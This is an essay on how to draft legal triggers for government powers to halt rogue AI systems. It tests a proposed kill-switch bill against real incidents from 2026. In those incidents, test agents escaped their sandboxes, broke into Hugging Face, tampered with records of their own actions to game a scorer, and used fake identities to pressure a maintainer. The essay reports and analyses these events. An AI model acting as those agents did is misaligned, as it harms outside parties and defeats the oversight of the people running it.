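# Drafting the legal trigger for standing authority to act against a rogue AI system

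## What a legal trigger is and what current law lacks

A legal trigger is the set of facts and findings that must be present before an official may use a legal power. Most coercive powers have one. A police officer needs grounds for suspicion before making an arrest, and a health inspector needs evidence of a hazard before closing a restaurant. Triggers now matter in AI policy because lawmakers want governments to be able to stop a rogue AI system, meaning one that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. Such a system might break into computer networks or copy itself onto other people's servers, possibly within minutes, and no legislature can pass a statute that quickly. Lawmakers are therefore interested in standing authority, a power that the legislature grants in advance and that officials may use whenever the facts satisfy its trigger, without a new law or order each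 time.

A crude statutory trigger might read: "If the Secretary has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system is operating outside anyone's control and is likely to cause deaths or the failure of essential services, the Secretary may cut its network access for 48 hours." No bill contains this wording, but it has all six parts of a trigger.

The target is "an AI system", which covers everything from a shop's chatbot to the most powerful models. A drafter could narrow it by training cost or company size. The conduct is operating outside anyone's control. The harm is deaths or the failure of essential services, and the word "likely" lets officials act on a forecast. The standard of evidence is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well short of proof. The Secretary decides alone, without a judge. The duration is 48 hours.

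Changing any of these parts changes the whole power. Without the harm requirement, it would cover a stray but harmless research program, and a temporary hold would become a ban if the 48-hour limit were removed. The parts also trade off against each other, because a legislature may tolerate thin evidence for a two-day hold that it would never accept for a permanent shutdown. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for corporate risk officers, is roughly right that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, and that the hard part is knowing what evidence triggers it and who may act.

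### Ordering a company and acting on a system

People use "kill switch" for two different powers. One is a shutdown order, in which an official tells a company to shut down an AI system. The company may be the developer, which builds the model, or the operator, which runs it and answers for what it does. The company's own staff carry out the order, using controls they already have. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would create a power of this kind by letting the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

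The other power is direct action, for when no cooperating operator controls the system. The model might be running on hijacked machines, or the operator might be unknown, or abroad and refusing to help. Officials would then have to disconnect servers, block traffic or enter computers remotely, and much of that equipment would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Besides the questions a shutdown order raises about how government may treat a regulated company, direct action raises questions about searches, third parties' property and foreign territory. A clause that authorizes shutdown orders does not also authorize direct action.

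Bill Gates has objected that the discussion is premature. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that nobody can shut down, and reports that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. His objection applies mainly to direct action, since an order is enough when the operator can still switch the system off. It also concerns present systems, whereas standing authority is meant for future events.

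Officials may not know at first which power they need. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face began containing the intrusion before it learned whose models were responsible, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). A government that could only give orders to companies would not have known which company to order in those first hours.

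The main reason to settle all this beforehand is speed. Ordinary rulemaking requires public notice and a comment period, and Congress is slower still. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on one of the AI bills of summer 2026, treats seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill as remarkably fast, and introduction is only the start of the process. The drawback of drafting early is that a definition written in 2026 will describe the systems of 2026. But officials who face an emergency without a power designed for it tend to use one that Congress wrote for something else, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

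### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the department ordered it to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

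The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models worldwide within hours because it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. R Street, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people sign up for such services with little more than an email address, and that anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. Knowing users' locations would not have been enough anyway, since the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

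Commerce did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Two features of export law would explain the form of the order. First, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Second, Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. The department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

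Whether the law extends that far depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit the statute best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign staff. Some of a model's outputs, such as working attack code, arguably count as controlled technology too, but that reading supports a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters fail to stop those outputs. The government's case was weakest for access itself, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes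 an expansion of the law to the "mere usage" of models. Rozenshtein still called the authority plausible. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court ruled on a challenge from the company, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort. On those facts the government had a fair case, because it had a credible report of a serious danger, had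 tried persuasion first, and had no statute written for the purpose.

Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. R Street said that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that the government took no such step against that model. It also said Commerce had acted on a third party's claim without published criteria or notice. Some critics suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models.

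On 26 June, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In return, Spencer Fane reports, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release and to share information about jailbreaks quickly. It also deployed a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Supporters of the order can fairly call that filter a gain in safety. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change" and set no criteria for doing so.

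The worry in this episode was that people would misuse a model still under its developer's control, not that a system had gone rogue. It is still the best available evidence of what an emergency order looks like without an agreed trigger. Two of the six parts were clear, since the order targeted two named models and the Commerce Secretary made the decision. The other four were missing or in dispute. Nobody outside the government could tell what conduct by a model would lead to such an order, or how grave the harm had to be. Officials had announced no standard of evidence, so there was no agreed way to judge whether the jailbreak was serious. The order had no public end date, and it lasted 18 days because the negotiations took that long. R Street's lasting worry was that any later administration could now use the same tool against any laboratory, which would amount to standing authority without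 a trigger.

Some of the criticism came from people who want government to have a power of this kind. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that government be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration and gave it 30 days to provide an unclassified answer. They asked what standards determine that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which legal authorities the administration meant to use, which agencies decide, and how a company can contest the decision. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. A drafted trigger answers most of these questions in advance.

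### Where legislation stands in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of the proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same month, the Senate blocked a bill from Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in a means of emergency shutdown (Giella). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses and must be reintroduced.

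On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three larger proposals that now lead the field. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft on 2 December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, while most other measures would wait 18 months.
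- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Of these, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a standing emergency power. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models "when they pose a serious and immediate danger". This description specifies a harm and a degree of urgency, but leaves the triggering conduct and the required standard of evidence to the text of the bill.

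President Trump has shown little interest in new powers. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (The New Daily, *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'*, 2026). Two weeks later he called for "tremendous self-regulation" (Raw Story, *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI*, 2026). He also promised before the midterm elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and Democrats then won both chambers.

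His administration has intervened more than these remarks suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach to model releases into law, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Trump's claim about existing power is also partly right, as Anthropic discovered in June, but it concerns power over companies. The main powers that Hashim and colleagues describe in the three bills likewise apply to developers, who must submit to tests, seek approval or halt a model when told to. An export licence or a halting order can't stop a copy running on stolen servers, because no company controls that copy and could comply.

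## Cases the trigger must catch and cases it must leave alone

It is better to list events before wording the trigger, decide for each one whether officials should be able to act, and check every draft against those decisions. Otherwise the drafter has nothing to judge the wording by. The drafter has to invent some of the cases, because a few of the events that lawmakers fear have not happened yet. But several real ones occurred in the summer of 2026, and the best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets.

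### The July incident, date by date

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on a hacking exam called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to see the most the models could do. The models ran as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. They ran inside sandboxes, which are isolated computers without open internet access. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives most of the dates.

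The first signs came during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal software server, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, where they used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. In May, a government official could have observed only a flood of odd posts on a small German wiki, which reporters did not trace to OpenAI until September.

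On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* fairly counts this among several warnings that the company missed, though one would also expect a model taking a hacking exam to scan a network. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the server out, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A government inspector working alongside the responders would have seen a hacking test damaging the tester's own equipment.

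Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down, but nobody at OpenAI knew it had happened.

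Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, and more than 17,000 logged events support that description. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. An official outside the two companies would not have had much to act on before 16 July, and by then the attack on Hugging Face was over. However, the agents were still moving through OpenAI's own network, where they were active from 13 to 19 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe.

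OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Officials who depended on a report from the company could not have acted sooner than the company did.

The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source.

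Fuller accounts followed on 26 August from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations it had asked to study the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, relays their count of about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out that the researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. The public therefore still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what its managers knew in May and June. Investigators with legal powers may yet improve on that account. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August, and Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI also faced a Republican-led Senate investigation.

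### Owner, goal and human direction

An official reading Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July could be fairly sure that AI agents had broken into a company's servers, but could not have known who owned the agents, what they were after, or whether a person was directing them.

Establishing the owner took until 20 July and required records from both companies. It took far longer with the German wiki. Seetharaman and Satter, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported on 4 September that the episode had begun in May and that OpenAI had known of it for weeks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that the agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, despite a moderator's efforts to remove them. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*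 describes the clues to ownership as traffic from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. This evidence was circumstantial, and OpenAI confirmed the link only after Reuters had published. A trigger that required officials to name the owner first would fail in the situations that call for direct action.

The agents' goal took even longer to establish, and the first account was wrong. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that all the evidence pointed to models fixated on finding the exam's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, having worked out how within hours of finding each other on the message board. According to Forlini, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as honestly earned. OpenAI's August summary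 adds that the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether answers were honestly earned. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. An official with a victim's server logs and a few hours to decide could not have worked out the goal.

There is still no simple answer to whether a human was behind the attack. People had told the models to hack, as KQED puts it, but nobody had told them to leave the test or break into another company. On 16 July, the same logs would also have been consistent with a criminal gang launching a swarm of agents and leaving it to run unattended.

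California's SB 53 already uses a legal test that depends on facts of this kind. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, they doubted that the incident met all of these requirements. On 10 August, a state emergency official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

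The August reports did not settle whether the agents had engaged in deception. The agents had tampered with records of their own actions, which sounds like deception, but their target was the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Lawyers could argue about that for months, so an official deciding on a 48-hour hold needs a test based on what a victim or a network operator can see.

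### Two incidents without an escape

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident that same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a challenge in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, they took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

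AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI still cannot say how far the agent took its targets to be real. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. A trigger that required a system to have abandoned its operator's task would miss these agents, because they were still pursuing the task they had been given.

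The other incident occurred at Irregular, a security company that tests models for the large AI laboratories. It had invented a company for the models to attack, and the name turned out to match a real web domain. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the models had been told they had no internet access, but that a configuration error had left it on. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that several models mistook the real site for part of the exercise, extracted credentials and got into a production database. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Semafor reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

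AISI had allowed its agents internet access on purpose, and Irregular had allowed it by mistake. No agent broke out of a sandbox in either incident, so a trigger based on "escape" would miss both, even though real outsiders came under attack. Neither incident called for direct action, since the people running the tests could stop them. AISI had finished containing its agents before any minister could plausibly have signed an order.

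### Eight test cases

Some of the test cases come directly from the real incidents, and the rest are based on them. The results below assume a temporary hold, meaning a brief, reversible measure such as cutting network access, because a permanent shutdown would need stronger grounds in every case.

| Case | Result to aim for | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| The July incident | Catch, once agents take over an outsider's machine | Yes: how early, and whether control was really lost |
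| A copied model on rented servers with no owner | Catch, by direct action if necessary | Hardly |
| A stolen model run by criminals | Catch for the first hold, then leave to criminal law | Yes |
| An authorised autonomous penetration test | Leave alone | No |
| A contained research test | Leave alone while it stays contained | Only over where containment ends |
| An abandoned but harmless agent | Leave alone | Over what counts as harmless |
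| A widely used model with a dangerous fault | Leave to a separate power over the developer | Yes |
| A defender's AI that follows an intruder into a third party's machines | Leave alone while the defender can recall it | Yes |

The easiest case to decide is a model that has copied itself onto servers rented under a false name and is breaking into other computers from there. No developer can switch it off, and no operator is responsible for it. Even then, direct action may not be the first step, because an order to the hosting company could cut the servers off within minutes. Officials would need to act directly on the machines if the host were abroad or ignored the order.

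The July agents were easier to stop because they ran in OpenAI's own test environment, and the company could end its tests. Bill Gates's objection that no system yet seizes computers in an unstoppable way affects how urgent this case is, but not what the answer should be. There may not be much time, either. In March, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) argued that systems able to automate months-long hacking campaigns could be only years away if progress continued at its historical pace.

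A trigger that did not cover the July incident would be hard to defend, because it is the best-known event of its kind. The obvious harm requirement is that deaths or the failure of essential services be likely. The incident probably would not meet it, since nobody was hurt and Hugging Face is not an essential service like a hospital or a power grid. A drafter who wants to cover the incident has to count the takeover of other people's computers as a harm in itself.

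People also disagree about when the power should become available. It could be in mid-May, when an agent was already using a stranger's login token, or on 27 June, when agents were moving around OpenAI's network. The best date is probably 9 July, when agents first ran their own code on an outsider's machine, in a container rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. A power that applied earlier might have prevented the whole episode, but it would also cover many minor test failures. The opposite objection is that OpenAI never lost control in any lasting sense, because it could stop the agents within hours once it looked. Arnold and Llerena say that "loss of control" arguably does not describe the incident, and anyone who agrees might leave it to reporting rules and ordinary computer-crime law.

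A stolen model still counts as rogue because the person in charge of it has no right to be. The argument for excluding it is that police already have warrants and criminal statutes for people who attack computers, and a special AI power could become a way around them. That argument is strong once officials know that criminals are involved. In the first hours they usually won't know, as Hugging Face's disclosure illustrates, so a trigger that required them to rule out a human director would be useless against the copied model as well. A sensible compromise would let the first hold cover both models and send the case to the police as soon as officials discover a human director.

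In a penetration test, a company pays someone to break into its systems to find weaknesses first. AI agents can now do this work with little supervision, and it looks like an attack to a network monitor. Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools flag most legitimate offensive actions as problems. Hugging Face had the same problem as a defender when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

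Stopping an authorised test would be a false positive, since officials would be treating a legitimate system as rogue. The test is legitimate because the target's owner has consented, so officials need a quick way to check whether that consent exists and how far it extends. The protection should end where the consent ends. It should not cover an agent that strays from its client's network into a neighbour's, which would be a version of the July incident.

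The trigger should also leave contained research tests alone, though for a different reason. Governments need such tests to learn what models can do. Most of AISI's 122 runs went as intended, and halting them would have deprived the public of useful knowledge. But ExploitGym was also supposed to be contained, and its agents got out. Any exclusion for red-teaming, the deliberate adversarial testing of AI systems, therefore has to depend on whether the test is actually contained, not on what the tester calls it. The period between 27 June and 7 July is a difficult case, because agents had taken over a server that they were not meant to control but that still belonged to OpenAI. The company should probably have stopped the tests then, but it is much less clear that the government should have been able to make it do so.

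A small business might go bankrupt while its AI agent keeps updating a price list on a prepaid server. Nobody controls this abandoned agent, so it would meet a trigger based only on lack of control, but it harms nobody and the hosting company can delete it at any time. OpenAI found a milder case on 29 July, when it discovered and shut down a little-used version from the research model's family, six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. Leftover systems of this kind are probably common.

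The copied model also runs without an owner, but it installed itself and is attacking others. A drafter can separate the two cases by requiring that the system cause harm or that it spread on its own. People would disagree about the German wiki, since thousands of unwanted edits are trivial on a national scale but ruinous for a volunteer who runs the site.

Ordinary users have the most at stake when the model is widely used. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, but customers were using a version with the safeguards switched on, and OpenAI reports no effect on its products. Cutting those customers off would have been a serious mistake. Even if the public version had a dangerous fault, it would not be rogue, because its developer could still repair or withdraw it. The natural remedy is an order to the developer, with notice and a chance to reply where time allows.

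However, a fault in a model with millions of users might do more damage in an afternoon than a lone copy on a rented server. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act appear to accept this, since they want emergency authority over any model that poses a serious and immediate danger. A drafter who follows them should at least make this a separate power with its own published criteria, which the June order to Anthropic lacked.

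Hugging Face came close to the conditions for the last case. It used its own AI agents to analyse the intruder's logs, but only on its own equipment. The intruder was working partly through an account at an outside company and partly through the Modal customer's container, so an agent sent after it would have entered machines belonging to bystanders. A defender that does this may well be breaking computer-crime law, but officials can identify and telephone it, and its agent is not a rogue system as long as the defender can call it back.

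Some would still want the trigger to cover a defender's agent that pursues an intruder into other people's networks, because a bystander whose network it breaks into cannot tell it from an attacker. Two automated systems fighting across those networks could also do more damage than the original intrusion. But a hold that reached the defender's agent first would leave the intruder free to carry on.

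## Defining the conduct that allows the government to act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the obvious bill to check against these cases because it defines most of its terms and ties the definitions to a power to shut systems down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The text posted by Lieu's office is a draft dated 13 July. That draft would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

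### Which systems, companies and incidents the bill covers

A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. Officials would value the computing at the going rate for cloud services in the United States, whatever the developer paid.

A "covered entity" operates a covered technology or a product built on one, offers that technology to others through an interface or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

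The conditions refer to "such technology", which could mean each model separately or all of a company's large models together. The unreleased research model in the July incident had no outside customers and no revenue, so OpenAI was a covered entity with respect to that model only under the second reading. The first reading is more literal, but it would exempt any model a laboratory keeps in-house, which may well be its most capable. It would also exempt a newly released model until the following calendar year.

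The Secretary may act after a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

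The draft defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that "is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, altering its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorised access to its own weights. The word "including" introduces these examples, so the list is open-ended and the test is whether the system pursues an unintended goal. It is less clear whether a system that does one of the four things meets the definition automatically, or only if it is also pursuing an unintended goal.

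Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires any harm, which is easy to miss from descriptions of the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a power to act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", and Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the draft, a coding agent that deletes a failed test from its log before a monitoring tool reads it has arguably concealed an action. Widely used models probably do something like this every day, so a Secretary who wanted to act against a large developer could usually find a covered incident.

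The main restraint is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may tell the company to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the whole system down. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn affected customers where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress. Defying the order can cost the company up to $20 million a day.

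A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Anthropic had less recourse in June, when nobody had published a procedure. But the draft sets no end date for an order. It also says that a "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. That clause does not exclude emergency orders, so a company whose off switch failed could argue that it had 30 days to repair it.

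### An incident that "has occurred"

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown would be justified. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A later clause lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation that "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur". Courts usually presume that such differences in wording are deliberate. On that presumption, the emergency power does not extend to an incident that is merely imminent, however strong the evidence.

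Many covered incidents come before any harm, so the Secretary can act, for example, once a model has hidden its actions from a monitor, even if nobody has been hurt. But a trigger that depends on what a system has already done leaves a gap when the first bad act is also the disastrous one, or when officials learn of a danger from a source other than the system. Suppose a laboratory's staff warn CISA that a model will probably copy itself to outside servers that night. The draft's example about weights requires the system to have attained access to the weights. An attempt might count as the pursuit of an unintended goal, but a credible prediction of an attempt would not.

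Supporters of the bill describe its trigger differently, apparently without noticing. In the statement from Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI describes authority to order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs", which fits the text. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation describes authority to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", a trigger the text does not contain. His organisation's announcement, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie), likewise says the government could require a shutdown "in the face of catastrophic risks". The draft uses the words "credible risk" in a passage about the graduated controls that the Secretary must consider making companies maintain. That passage concerns what a company must be able to do, and gives the Secretary no extra power to order the company to do it.

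Adding "is occurring or is about to occur" to the emergency clause would let officials shut down a system based on a forecast, so the drafter would have to decide how reliable the forecast must be.

A second timing problem is how soon the Secretary finds out about an incident. The draft gives companies 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it, but the July break-in was over in a few days. A power meant for the first hours of an attack needs a faster source of information, which in practice would often be the victim.

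### Whose intention counts

The draft does not define "developer" or "operator", and the "or" between them is ambiguous. A goal "not intended by the developer or operator" could be one that neither of them intended, or one that at least one of them did not intend. The "neither" reading is more natural in ordinary English, as in "not approved by the bank or the court". But developers and operators often want different things from a model, so several important cases depend on which reading applies.

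| Case | If neither must have intended the goal | If it is enough that one did not |
|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a hosted chatbot to write attack code | Covered, if a user is not an operator | Covered |
| A business runs the model in its own product and aims it at a rival's network | Not covered | Covered |
| A thief runs stolen weights | Not covered, if the thief is an operator | Covered |
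| A model refuses its operator's request because of the developer's safety rules | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| A copied model runs with no operator | Covered | Covered |

The jailbreak result depends on treating operators and users as different people. The draft suggests this distinction elsewhere, where it tells companies to notify each "operator or user". On that reading, an ordinary user who tricks a chatbot into writing attack code is not its operator, and neither the developer nor the operator wanted the code. The definition refers only to the developer's and operator's goals, though one could reasonably object that the model is pursuing the user's goal and has not escaped anyone's control in the usual sense.

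A stolen model raises a more basic problem. A thief who loads the weights onto a server and gives the model instructions is, in practice, operating it. If the thief counts as an "operator", then under the "neither" reading the model is doing what its operator intended, and the definition doesn't cover it. A drafter can avoid this by writing "lawful operator" or "a person entitled to direct the system".

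The looser reading covers the thief, but it also covers much else. Developers of general-purpose models do not foresee most of their customers' uses, so under this reading a shop that uses a model for an unforeseen task could be running a loss-of-control scenario. Worse, the looser reading would arguably let the government shut down a model for refusing to help its operator with something dangerous, even though the refusal follows the developer's safety rules.

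The sponsors seem to want the bill to cover jailbreaks. In their statement, they describe Commerce's use of export law against Anthropic in June as awkward and promise that the bill addresses that incident, along with future cases of "insufficient guardrails". It is doubtful that the draft's wording does so, whichever way one reads "or". A trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak to officials, which was probably structured testing, and the draft excludes that. The danger was also that other people might use the technique later, but the draft requires an incident to have "occurred". The separate power over developers should cover weak guardrails, so that the definition of "loss of control" does not have to be stretched to include them.

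*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, summarises the bill's definition as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The summary leaves out the operator and replaces the goal with an action. It is inaccurate, but it would make a better test in one respect, because officials can observe an action.

### An order with nobody to receive it

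The Secretary's order goes to "the covered entity at issue". When a commercial model misbehaves on its developer's servers, that entity is the developer, and the bill works as intended. If a copy is running on servers rented under a false name, the order may not reach anyone who can stop it. The copy still satisfies the trigger, because it is surely in a loss-of-control scenario and remains a covered technology, since its development cost has not changed. But its developer can no longer stop it. The company that owns the servers can, but it probably does not offer the model to customers or make $500 million from it, so it would not be a covered entity.

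*AI Kill Switches*, a November briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the many levels at which someone can interrupt an AI system, from a single chip or a whole data centre to a network address or a user account. Whoever has technical control at a given level can carry out an order to interrupt the system, but may be neither its developer nor its owner. An official therefore has to find out where the incident is coming from, which interruption would stop it with the least disruption, and who can make it. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures at once, according to the briefing.

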